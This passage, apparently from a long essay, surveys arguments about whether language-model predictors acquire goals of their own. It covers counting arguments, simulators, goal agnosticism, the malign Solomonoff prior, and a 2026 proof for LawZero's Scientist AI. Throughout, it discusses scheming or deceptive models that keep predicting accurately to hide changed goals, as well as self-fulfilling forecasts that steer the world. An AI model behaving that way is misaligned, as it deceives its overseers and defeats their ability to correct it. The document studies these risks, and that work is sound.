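Their argument is stronger for a large language model than for the bank example. Once the bank model outputs 5%, it has nothing more to learn from identical balance sheets, so training could leave its unused machinery in place. A language model still has errors to reduce, and its unused weights could help reduce them. The argument is weaker if the scheming part shares its machinery with something useful. A planning system might help the model predict what people with plans will write, and training would then keep it for that reason.

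### Counting possible goals

Many arguments for deceptive alignment rely on the number of goals compatible with good training performance. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if many objectives fit the data equally well, most models that perform well will have an objective other than the intended one. Carlsmith argues more cautiously that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still perform well, so there seem to be many ways for training to produce one, and the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out. Carlsmith admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

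Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. In their example, a network is trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of those problems correctly, and the proportion of these that also get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet trained networks do learn to solve new problems. Networks that generalise badly are possible, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, so the functions that fit the data are not all equally likely to result from it. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI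 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are divided up. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the circumference, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. A count of possible goals likewise depends on how the goals are described.

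Hubinger replied that a valid argument should count algorithms, not functions. A simple function corresponds to more settings of the weights than a complicated one does, so counting settings can predict that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a short specification leaves more details free to vary. This answers the objection that counting must predict failure on new addition problems. But someone who expects scheming must then show that more settings of the weights lead to it than to honest prediction, and counting imaginable goals does not show that.

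Those who expect more such settings usually argue that a single goal is simpler than separate machinery for every kind of task. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from late 2023, the researcher Alex Turner calls this "incredibly weak evidence" that a model would pursue roughly the same goal in every situation. Turner accepts that language models sometimes plan, but sees planning as one of many routines they use. The other participant thinks a model might use shared machinery to predict many different planners, and considers simplicity weak but real evidence for this. Even if that is right, shared planning machinery would not by itself lead the bank model to plan for a better score.

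Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to an experiment in which a small change to the data resolved an ambiguity about a model's goal. Researchers trained a model on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This remedy would not work as easily for the bank model. In the game, a model with the wrong goal misses the coin and loses reward. But if the bank model's developers added cases in which the newspaper had published the model's own forecasts, a forecast of 99% would come true and incur a loss of only 0.056, so training for accuracy would not correct it.

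## The view that the goals belong to the agents being predicted

Unlike the old bank records, most of the text that language models learn from was written by people who wanted something. Suppose the newspaper gives a base model the opening of a letter by a short seller, a trader who profits when the bank's shares fall, and prints whatever the model writes next. An accurate continuation will be an attempt to frighten depositors, and it may start a run on the bank. If the letter is by the bank's chairman instead, the same weights will produce a letter that reassures them.

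Some researchers think goal-directed behaviour in predictors generally follows this pattern. They expect the goals in a human-text predictor's output to belong to the people and characters whose words it predicts, and the predictor to have none of its own. Those words affect the world when someone acts on them or a surrounding program carries them out.

### Simulators

The best-known version of this view is the simulator account, which the pseudonymous researcher janus published in 2022. Earlier writers had sorted possible AI systems into agents that pursue goals unprompted, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. According to janus, GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, fits none of these categories and works more like a law of physics, which gives the next state of the world from the present one. Depending on the starting state, the same law can produce the behavior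 of a person pursuing goals or a rock rolling downhill, but the law itself has no goals. In a language model, the weights correspond to the law and the prompt to the starting state. janus called the model a simulator, and the characters and things that appear in its text simulacra.

This view explains how one model can write as both the short seller and the chairman. But janus called GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning to the extent that training has produced a model that only predicts. People who think the training data don't determine the model's goal doubt that it has. The view describes what a pure predictor would be like, so it needs a further argument that training will produce one.

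### Goal agnosticism

Another pseudonymous researcher, porby, offers such an argument in an *FAQ* about a property called "goal agnosticism". A system has the property if it meets two conditions:

1. A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction.
2. Nobody can accurately describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The simplest good description is of an agent that values only giving the right output for each input.

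The word "unconditional" is important because any agent can be redescribed as following a long list of rules about what to output for each input. The test is whether a description in terms of preferences about the world also fits. Such a description would fit the consequence-aware bank model, which prefers the bank's fate to be easy to predict and picks its published forecasts accordingly, but not a model that only prints its estimate.

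To show why the first condition is needed, porby imagines two machines joined by a switch. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, since everything it does depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is disastrous. A broadly trained language model is more like a machine whose switch has 10^500 positions, one of which gives DevilBot. The number is only an illustration, and the low odds it implies apply to settings chosen blindly, whereas users choose prompts deliberately, often to get the most capable behaviour they can.

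### Why broad prediction might produce it

Suppose a model learns to predict both chess players and players of antichess, a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. Suppose also that in a certain position, chess players save their queen 90% of the time and antichess players 2%. A model that didn't distinguish between the two kinds of player and forecast the average, 46%, would have an expected log loss of 0.76 on the chess games, compared with 0.33 if it correctly forecast 90%. Gradient descent would therefore make each set of preferences depend on which game is being played.

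Adding more games, players of every skill level, ordinary writing, computer programs and logs of physical experiments leaves fewer preferences common to all the data. A preference that showed up regardless of context would make some predictions worse, and porby puts the chance of one developing gradually in such training at effectively zero. The exception is a model trained only to predict people, which might keep the preferences all people share. This doesn't worry porby much, but most people want to stay alive, and a powerful AI system that wanted the same might resist being switched off.

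The same reasoning counts against a desire to predict well, because training on stored text penalises a model for giving up accuracy now to improve later predictions. If developers instead used reinforcement learning and rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, giving up accuracy early could increase the total reward, and training could reinforce that behaviour.

All of this concerns preferences that reduce accuracy during training. The consequence-aware bank model's preference doesn't, because it changes no forecast on the old records. The FAQ comes closest to this case when it discusses predictions that influence what they predict. Porby accepts that training may leave such predictions unconstrained in principle, but expects the prompt to narrow them in practice, and in different directions for different prompts. The predictions would amount to a goal only if the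 model consistently favoured harmful self-confirming ones. When porby tried a self-referring prompt on GPT-4 eight times, the answers were "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence" and "unity" once each. The answers weren't arbitrary, although GPT-4 had been trained further as an assistant. But a model that always picked the best-scoring forecast would also give different answers to different prompts, so variety in the answers doesn't rule out a common rule for choosing them.

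### What prompts, training and programs can add

A system built on a goal-agnostic predictor may not be goal-agnostic itself. Given the record of a grandmaster's game, a predictor will produce strong moves, and the simulated player acts as if it wanted to win. porby doesn't expect this player to sacrifice everything else to win, because the model is continuing the record of a game and people who play chess don't behave that way. A predictor trained to reproduce one particular person in all circumstances would have that person's preferences. Someone who prompts a strong predictor for a catastrophic plan may get one, so porby would treat such systems as riskier than nuclear weapons.

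Further training can also make a character permanent. A base model plays a helpful assistant when the prompt calls for one, whereas a model trained as an assistant plays it by default. Developers often do this training with reinforcement learning, and they add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. One reason may be that a cautious predictor gives some probability to many odd actions in unfamiliar situations, because it can't be sure what the trusted person would do. Always taking an action to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward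 can outweigh.

It is less clear that a program or person turns a predictor into an agent just by acting on its answers. In one online discussion, a participant argued that an AI whose advice people follow is already an agent. Another replied that agents are worrying because they select outputs to cause an outcome, and so change those outputs when people try to prevent it. An oracle that selects answers because they are true doesn't do this, however people respond. The first participant asked about someone who requests code for a robot and installs whatever comes back. On the simulator view, the result depends on whose code the model is predicting. If it is the code of an engineer with a hidden purpose, the robot may serve that purpose even though the predictor didn't select the code for what the robot would do.

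### A hypothesis with an agent inside it

Paul Christiano described in 2016 how an agent might influence a predictor without anyone prompting for one. His argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and the predictor's forecast is a weighted average of the programs' forecasts. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

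1. The predictor gives most weight to short programs that have matched all the data so far.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings develop in some of these.
3. The beings realise that a predictor in another world may be simulating them. If their output matches its data, they can influence that world.
4. They don't know what the data are, so they pick an important world at random and output what someone there would observe. A few happen to match.
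5. The programs containing those few keep their weight as long as they go on predicting correctly.
6. At a moment when a mistake would serve the beings, they output one. For example, it might lead people to build an AI that works for them.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, named after this way of weighting programs, supports the second step by arguing that a universe with regular laws may take very few bits to specify. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, produces rich patterns.

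This argument doesn't require a reward for steering the world. Suppose one program models the banks directly and another contains such beings, and both forecast 5% on every old record. Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Both programs always gave the same probability, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged after a million records. Then the programs make a forecast that matters to the beings, and the beings' program outputs 99%. If that program is ten bits longer than the direct one, it has 1/1,024 of the direct program's weight, and the combined forecast rises only from 5% to 5.1%. If it is ten bits shorter, the combined forecast is 98.9%.

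The beings' program would then lose most of its weight after an ordinary mistake, though perhaps too late to matter. Kosoy noted that a self-confirming prediction would instead increase the program's weight. If depositors read the forecast of 99% and the bank fails, the weight of the program that forecast 99% rises almost 20-fold relative to that of the program that forecast 5%. In a frozen model, neither outcome would change the programs' weights.

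The outcome therefore depends on which program is shorter. Cohen and Hutter argue that the program containing the beings is almost certainly not the shorter one, because it has to describe beings who choose a world at random from the important and exploitable ones and happen to choose ours. A simpler program could choose from the same set of worlds directly. It would need just as much luck to choose ours, and it would contain no beings waiting to introduce an error.

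They also think Christiano's argument starts from an error. He observes that an explanation has to specify where in the world the data come from as well as the laws of that world, and that this takes enough bits to leave room for a shorter explanation. They argue that the beings have to find the same place, so explaining the data through them saves no bits. They add that if such an explanation were the simplest, people ought to believe it about their own experience, which would be like Descartes' worry that a demon was deceiving him.

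A defender of Christiano could answer that the simpler program must also define the set of "important and exploitable" worlds. That might take many bits, whereas intelligent beings could work it out from a short set of physical laws. Cohen and Hutter reply that intelligence alone wouldn't lead beings to attempt the scheme. They would also have to be willing to spend resources on it without ever learning whether it had worked, and specifying such beings takes further bits. Neither side has calculated the lengths of the programs. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will actually build.

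A language model also does far too little computation per word to simulate a universe. The fifth step might still apply to real models. If part of a network predicts accurately because doing so serves its own goals, its predictions on past data would not cause training to remove it. Christiano's argument is about short programs and gives little evidence about whether such a part would arise in a network.

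### A completion that makes itself true

Participants in a discussion under a short post by the researcher Matt MacDermott described a scenario that doesn't require an agent inside the predictor. One suggested that developers could avoid encouraging self-fulfilling predictions by training only on predictions that nobody sees until the outcome is known, as with counterfactual oracles.

The reply was that a superintelligent model could work out that self-fulfilling predictions exist, even if its training data contained none. Suppose people ask it to complete some text, X. The model considers that a hostile AI may have already taken over, studied the model's weights and filled the solar system with completions of X designed to corrupt any model that reads them. These would outnumber all other completions of X. The model therefore outputs one, reads its own output as it continues, and becomes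 the hostile AI that it predicted. Another commenter called this far-fetched and said they would gladly swap the usual worries about agents for worries like this one.

The scenario is useful because the model only makes what it takes to be the best prediction, without choosing its answer for its effects, and the aims come from the AI it has imagined. But two of its assumptions look weak. The model must consider the takeover a real possibility before anything has happened, and it must count every copy of X in the solar system, so that one unlikely world with countless copies outweighs many likely worlds with a few. Training on stored text gives a model little reason to count that way, since the text contains no such copies and every prediction that relied on them would have scored badly.

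### Would advanced imitation be catastrophic?

Cohen and Hutter begin their defence of imitation by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took over and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes hard towards good imitation. One critic objected that nobody knows what people would do with that much power, since nobody has had it.

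Predicting people also differs from imitating them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. A predictor could produce work beyond the ability of anyone it had seen by predicting what a more capable person would write under some imagined condition, though it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do. The fact that no human has ever taken over the world is less reassuring about these imagined, more capable people.

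Besides Christiano's argument, Cohen and Hutter answer five others. They reply to Hubinger and colleagues' argument about deceptive alignment partly by saying that training would gradually replace the deceptive part. The other four arguments are attempts to show that accurate imitation can lead to dangerous planning.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions would want more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this decision-maker would only need to know how its choices affect the computation it is part of. That computation has never visibly affected the outside world before finishing, so a world model that includes such effects would be more complicated and no more accurate.

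David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. But the imitator has to fit all of its data, and most of the data clearly show ordinary human behavior. A model that switched to perfect planning in a few contexts would be more complicated than one that imitated people in all of them.

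In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is in the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter think this could happen only if someone's prompt began such a story. Even then, they argue, the model would be predicting a human author, and a human who can write that a character takes over the world doesn't know how to actually do it. This reply is weaker if the model can go beyond the authors it has read.

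Yudkowsky also argued, in 2023, that a model able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say that a planning routine only returns a plan. If it works out which emails a person should send to get computers built, someone still has to send the emails. The plan could take effect by itself only if the routine were planning which values to write into the computer's own memory, which imitating people never requires. The reply is convincing for a model that only prints text. But if a surrounding program sends every email the model writes, the simulated person's plan goes ahead without the model having any goal.

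### Where the view gives ground

Like those who ask for a causal path, people who hold this view think that the predictor itself is unlikely to have goals and that training on stored text never rewards it for its effects on the world. They use the second point to argue that training would not produce a desire to predict well. But they can't accept the strong conclusion as it stands, because a frozen model that continues the short seller's letter does steer the letter's readers. Training selected for this ability by rewarding accuracy on text that people had written for their own purposes.

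People who hold this view concede to those who think the data leave the goal open that a predictor with a hidden goal is possible. porby describes the most likely route to one. Training might build a general planning component that can easily be pointed at any target, and the model might come to use it for a large share of its predictions. Once the component could recognise training, its target might switch from making predictions to something else, and it would keep predicting accurately to hide the change. porby strongly doubts that prediction leads to such a component, that the switch could happen too fast for gradient descent to correct, and that the component could take on the extra task without predicting worse. The risk would be higher in a model with a lot of unconstrained computation between its input and its output. porby has no proof that future language models will be goal-agnostic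 and doesn't think small experiments could provide one, but would make a very large change of mind if experiments gave evidence that they won't be.

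## A 2026 attempt to prove that a predictor stays without goals

Porby had no proof that future models would be goal-agnostic. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a proof about a predictor that estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing text. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that training does not strongly favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with a similar loss. Bengio and colleagues argue for that assumption but do not prove it.

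Most of them work at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces unintended goals to both stages of language-model training. Learning to predict human text teaches a model to imitate people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then pushes it to act as a more coherent agent. LawZero therefore wants to replace both stages.

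### A predictor of facts

LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that takes a statement, with any relevant context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. A language model instead outputs probabilities for how a text will continue.

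Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a particular source said at a particular time. The short seller's letter, for example, becomes a record that its author wrote on 3 March that the bank would fail, which is true whatever happens to the bank. During training, the predictor also has to estimate whether the claim itself is true, since its truth might explain why the short seller made it, as might the wish to make money. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would repeat the claim, while one trained on sourced records would mostly learn about the people who make it.

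The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior. In principle, the prior gives some probability to every candidate causal model of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Updating this prior on a fixed dataset with Bayes' rule gives exactly one probability for each question. The loss must be zero only for a predictor that always gives that probability. Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly, and Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the loss but don't specify a complete training algorithm.

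This target would distinguish between the two bank models, which ordinary training on the old records could not do. Those models disagree only about forecasts that the newspaper will publish. The new design requires training on questions about publication, such as whether the bank will fail if the newspaper prints 99%. In the simple version of the example, the right answer to that question is 99%, and for a printed forecast of 5% it is 5%. The predictor gives both answers, and a separate program uses criteria that people can inspect to decide which forecast to print. A predictor that distorted its answers to get one of the forecasts printed would have a higher loss, provided that training covered those questions well enough. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

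The same program acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds the figure.

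### What training may not use

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. The player can guarantee an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant never to reward a predictor for making its own predictions come true.

Under the informal rule, the loss, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions may not favour or penalise a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This includes predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, so training on stored data is not enough to satisfy the rule. Suppose the newspaper's developers trained several models on the old records, simulated how depositors would react to each one's forecasts and kept the model whose forecasts came true most often in the simulation.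 They would break the rule even if no real depositor had seen a forecast, because they would have selected a model for its predicted effects.

The predictor may still learn about consequences. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping this separate from selection by splitting the loss into one part for explaining past data and another for predicting the future. The developers would then prevent the second part's gradients from changing the beliefs that the first part had produced. Otherwise, a predictor might lower its loss on questions about the future by adopting a view of the past that made the future look easier to predict.

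The rule requires developers to ensure the weak conclusion of the causal-path argument, that nothing in training rewarded steering the world. It doesn't establish the strong conclusion, that the model will not steer. To support that conclusion, the paper adds a mathematical account of what it means to have no preference, and then an argument about how rare dangerous predictors are.

### Shuffling equally likely futures

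Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal as something that breaks a symmetry. A goal-directed agent prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, objected that a model trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player once people treated its outputs as moves. Bengio and colleagues accept that a program built around their predictor may be an agent, and their theorem concerns only harm that originates in the predictor.

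Their formal definition starts from all the ways the world could go, each with its prior probability. A shuffle exchanges possible futures for one another while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. For example, if a fair coin will land after the predictor is in use, a shuffle can swap the futures in which it lands heads with those in which it lands tails. Write σ for the shuffle and Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to y in context x. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

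Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

For the coin, this means giving heads and tails the same probability, so both get 50%.

The Bayesian posterior always passes this test. Let P be the prior and D the dataset. The data belong to the past, so the shuffle leaves D alone, and it also preserves every prior probability. Therefore

P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy, σx, D) / P(σx, D) = P(y, x, D) / P(x, D) = P(y | x, D).

A partly trained predictor will usually fail the test because its errors are lopsided. It might, for example, give heads a 60% chance on a fair coin. The proof therefore requires invariance of the training process, not of every predictor produced during training. A predictor that gives heads 60% must have the same loss as its mirror image, which gives tails 60%, and training must treat the two alike.

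This prevents training from systematically favouring heads, but a particular run can still produce a predictor that does. If the starting weights are equally likely to lean either way, an error towards heads is as likely as one towards tails, but the symmetry doesn't make either rare. Invariant training therefore removes one reason why training would produce a particular goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a predictor has no goal. The theorem still has to account for goals that arise by accident.

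### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues use a simple world to show what invariance would rule out. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability that the marker will move right. If the published probability is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so a predictor could steer the marker while staying accurate.

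The relevant shuffle is a mirror. It swaps every future with one in which the marker makes the opposite moves and the forecasts are reversed, so that a 70% chance of moving right becomes 30%. An invariant predictor at position z must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

In other words, its forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 100%, and its forecast at 0 must be 50%. The table shows three ways of steering and the forecasts each would require.

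| Position | Towards +3 | Towards 0 | Towards the nearer of −3 and +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| −1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| +3 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The predictor has to push right at both −1 and +1 to bring the marker to +3 from anywhere. Its forecasts at those two positions add up to 150%, so it isn't invariant. An invariant predictor that pushes right at +1 has to push left just as hard at −1.

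Steering towards 0 passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image, yet it gives the predictor real control over the marker. If every forecast were 50%, the marker would typically be about 100 steps from the start after 10,000 steps. With the forecasts in the middle column, it would spend about 78% of its time within one step of 0. The forecasts in the last column also pass. Starting from 0, chance decides whether the marker goes to −3 or +3, but the predictor reliably keeps it about three steps from where it began. If being three steps away in either direction were harmful, invariance would give no protection.

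The same limitation applies to the banks. Suppose two banks have identical balance sheets and histories. A shuffle can swap their futures, so an invariant predictor cannot favour the failure of one over the other. But the swap does not change the event that at least one of them fails, so a preference for that event would pass this test. A shuffle also cannot exchange failure for survival, because failure has a probability of 5% and survival 95%.

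The result also depends on the prior. The mirror preserves probabilities in the random walk only because the paper assumes that all forecasts are equally likely beforehand. A second example needs no such assumption. Its positions form a circle and the marker starts at a random point, so every position is equivalent to every other and an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any particular one. How much protection invariance gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries move the harmful outcome elsewhere, which the paper calls "a critical caveat that we do not analyze in this paper".

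### The theorem and its proof

The theorem starts with a harmful event H that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. It does not use the random walk or the shuffles. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set threshold, compared with never releasing a prediction. A threshold of ln 2, or about 0.69, corresponds to doubling the odds. If H had a 1% chance without any predictions, a predictor would then be dangerous if it raised that chance above about 1.98%.

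Training starts from random weights, so before it begins there is already a probability distribution over possible predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort these predictors into narrow bands by their loss and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

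Suppose one in a billion random predictors in a band is dangerous. If one in a million trained predictors in the same band is dangerous, training has multiplied the fraction by 1,000.

The theorem states that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. To prove it, write A for the set of dangerous predictors, B for a band, and Pr_t for probabilities at training step t. The total probability is a weighted average over the bands:

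Pr_t(A) = Σ Pr_t(B) Pr_t(A | B).

By the definition of C_bad, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before training. By the definition of R_shell, that earlier fraction was at most R_shell. So

Pr_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ Pr_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

Training can therefore move any number of predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones without weakening the bound, as long as it doesn't change the mix within any band.

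To illustrate with invented figures, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Developers could then train 1,000 predictors independently with at most a 0.1% chance of producing any dangerous ones. If C_bad is a billion and R_shell is unchanged, the bound is uninformative, because it only says that the probability is at most 1.

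If training reliably produced dangerous predictors in a band where they used to be one in a billion, C_bad would have to be a billion. The formal assumption would still hold, because it requires only that C_bad be finite. The theorem provides reassurance only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell, which requires a separate argument.

### Why the authors expect dangerous predictors to be rare

Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. This harm occurs only if the predictor judges a harmful reply safe in all 100 critical exchanges with each user. If 1% of predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

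The paper describes this as only an illustration and states that its theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the dangerous fraction could be far larger, because a single fault, such as a mistaken idea of what harms people, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million had that fault, the dangerous fraction would be at least 10^−6. An inner optimiser whose goal was to bring about the harm would also be a single cause of many errors.

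An appendix replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 100 matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, the 100 questions receive on average 0.01% of the total squared error. Suppose a dangerous predictor needs 0.1%. A standard bound puts the fraction of predictors with that much below 10^−145. (The formula in the appendix gives 10^−305, but it has the two arguments of its divergence in the wrong order. The main theorem doesn't use it.)

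Real networks don't make errors equally in every direction. The paper acknowledges that dangerous errors may lie along directions in which the loss barely changes and which many predictors share, in which case they might no longer be rare. It includes a correction for the difference between its idealised distribution and actual random weights, but gives no measurement of that correction.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no information about which predictors are dangerous. Training depends on things like gradients, remaining errors and the curvature of the loss, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors within a band only if one of these happened to correlate with danger. The proposed test for such a correlation is to take predictors with similar losses and check whether their gradients or errors reveal which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

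### When danger comes with capability

If the predictor contained an inner optimiser, the correlation would not be accidental. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because such systems are unusually general. If so, training could favour dangerous predictors without any signal about danger, just by favouring the general machinery that makes them good at prediction.

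The loss bands remove part of this problem. If consequentialists have lower losses, training will move towards bands that contain more of them, and R_shell already allows for the worst band. But two predictors can have the same loss and differ in how easily gradient descent finds them. Suppose that in one band, most random predictors rely on millions of separate rules, while a few use a general planner that gradient descent readily builds. Training would then produce planners far more often than picking weights at random from that band would, and C_bad would be large if the planners were dangerous.

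Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether dangerous answers come from an inner optimiser or an ordinary error. To cause the harm, the predictor has to depart from the honest posterior in a coordinated pattern, and such patterns are rare within any band. They also expect two features of the design to work against a hidden optimiser:

- A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor estimates the probability of each one. An optimiser that used these statements to reach a misleading answer would have to make them mutually inconsistent, which increases the loss, or reveal its aims to anyone who read them.
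- Errors on questions about safety increase the loss directly, because the design requires such questions to have a significant weight in training.

The first part of this reply supports a small R_shell, but the objection concerns C_bad. Even if a pattern is rare among random predictors, training could make it more common. The authors acknowledge this by treating C_bad as a separate assumption. They also accept that some of what a network represents may never appear in the Explainer's statements.

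The penalty for dangerous errors may also be small. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and the predictor answers 1% of them dangerously, estimating the chance of harm at 1% when the posterior probability is 30%. If the loss is the average excess log loss, each of these answers adds about 0.78 before averaging, but together they raise the average by less than 0.0001. Long enough training would correct this, since the loss is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior. But the errors could easily persist while the predictor still has larger errors elsewhere.

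The paper includes a fallback argument for readers who reject the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one built on the posterior. This argument avoids both R_shell and C_bad, but it describes a limit that no actual predictor reaches, and the theorem was supposed to cover the predictors that training produces before that limit.

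### Rare predictors and plentiful goals

Dangerous predictors can be rare even if most of the goals compatible with good performance are bad, as in the argument from counting goals. For example, a band might contain 10^15 equally likely predictors, of which a million pursue some goal, and all but ten of those goals might be harmful. Then 99.999% of the predictors with goals would be dangerous, but only about one in a billion of all the predictors in the band would be.

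People who argue from counting goals start with a model that already has a goal and performs well, and consider which goal it is likely to have. Bengio and colleagues count whole predictors, including the vast majority that have no goal, and count each in proportion to how likely random weights are to produce it. People who expect scheming and people who expect honest prediction therefore disagree mainly about whether training tends to produce models with goals at all, and neither count settles that question.

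Belrose and Pope object to counting goals because a similar count would wrongly predict that trained networks never generalise. Their objection also applies here. Only a tiny fraction of error patterns are dangerous, but that doesn't show that training will avoid them.

However, Bengio and colleagues start from something better than a plain count of functions. R_shell depends on the probability of each predictor under random weights, which already favours simple functions, and C_bad allows for any further bias from training. The theorem therefore holds whatever that bias is, but the whole dispute is then about how large C_bad is. The geometric argument for a small R_shell is easier to challenge, because it starts by assuming that all directions of error are equally likely.

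### Testing the assumptions

Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be calculated directly in practice. They suggest looking for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, across many random starting points and training runs. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Even 10,000 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a run producing one is below about 0.03%. The testers would also need to be able to recognise a dangerous predictor.

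R_shell is especially hard to estimate in the low-loss bands, which matter most. A network with random weights is almost never as accurate as a trained one, so developers can't draw a sample of accurate random networks and count how many are dangerous. The paper mentions sampling methods from statistical physics that might help. Until someone applies them, the intuition that a random network is too incompetent to cause complicated harm is based on high-loss bands, and there is no reason to assume it holds for competent networks.

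Even a small bound would leave some dangers outside the theorem. Danger is measured by the honest posterior, so a predictor counts as safe if the available evidence gives no sign of the harm it would cause. The proof also relies on the assumption that the posterior is safe behind its own guardrail. Many answers that are each acceptable could together have a large effect. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the guarantee concerns an AI acting badly of its own accord and does not cover people using it for bad ends.

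Published criticism has mostly addressed the wider proposal or earlier results. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the approach would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a bound on harm that Bengio and others published in 2025. One of the main limitations it identifies is that the bound assumes the true explanation is among the candidates. The 2026 paper keeps a version of this assumption, on the grounds that natural language and computer code can express so much. The new bound doesn't rely on this assumption, but the paper's argument that the predictor will be accurate does.

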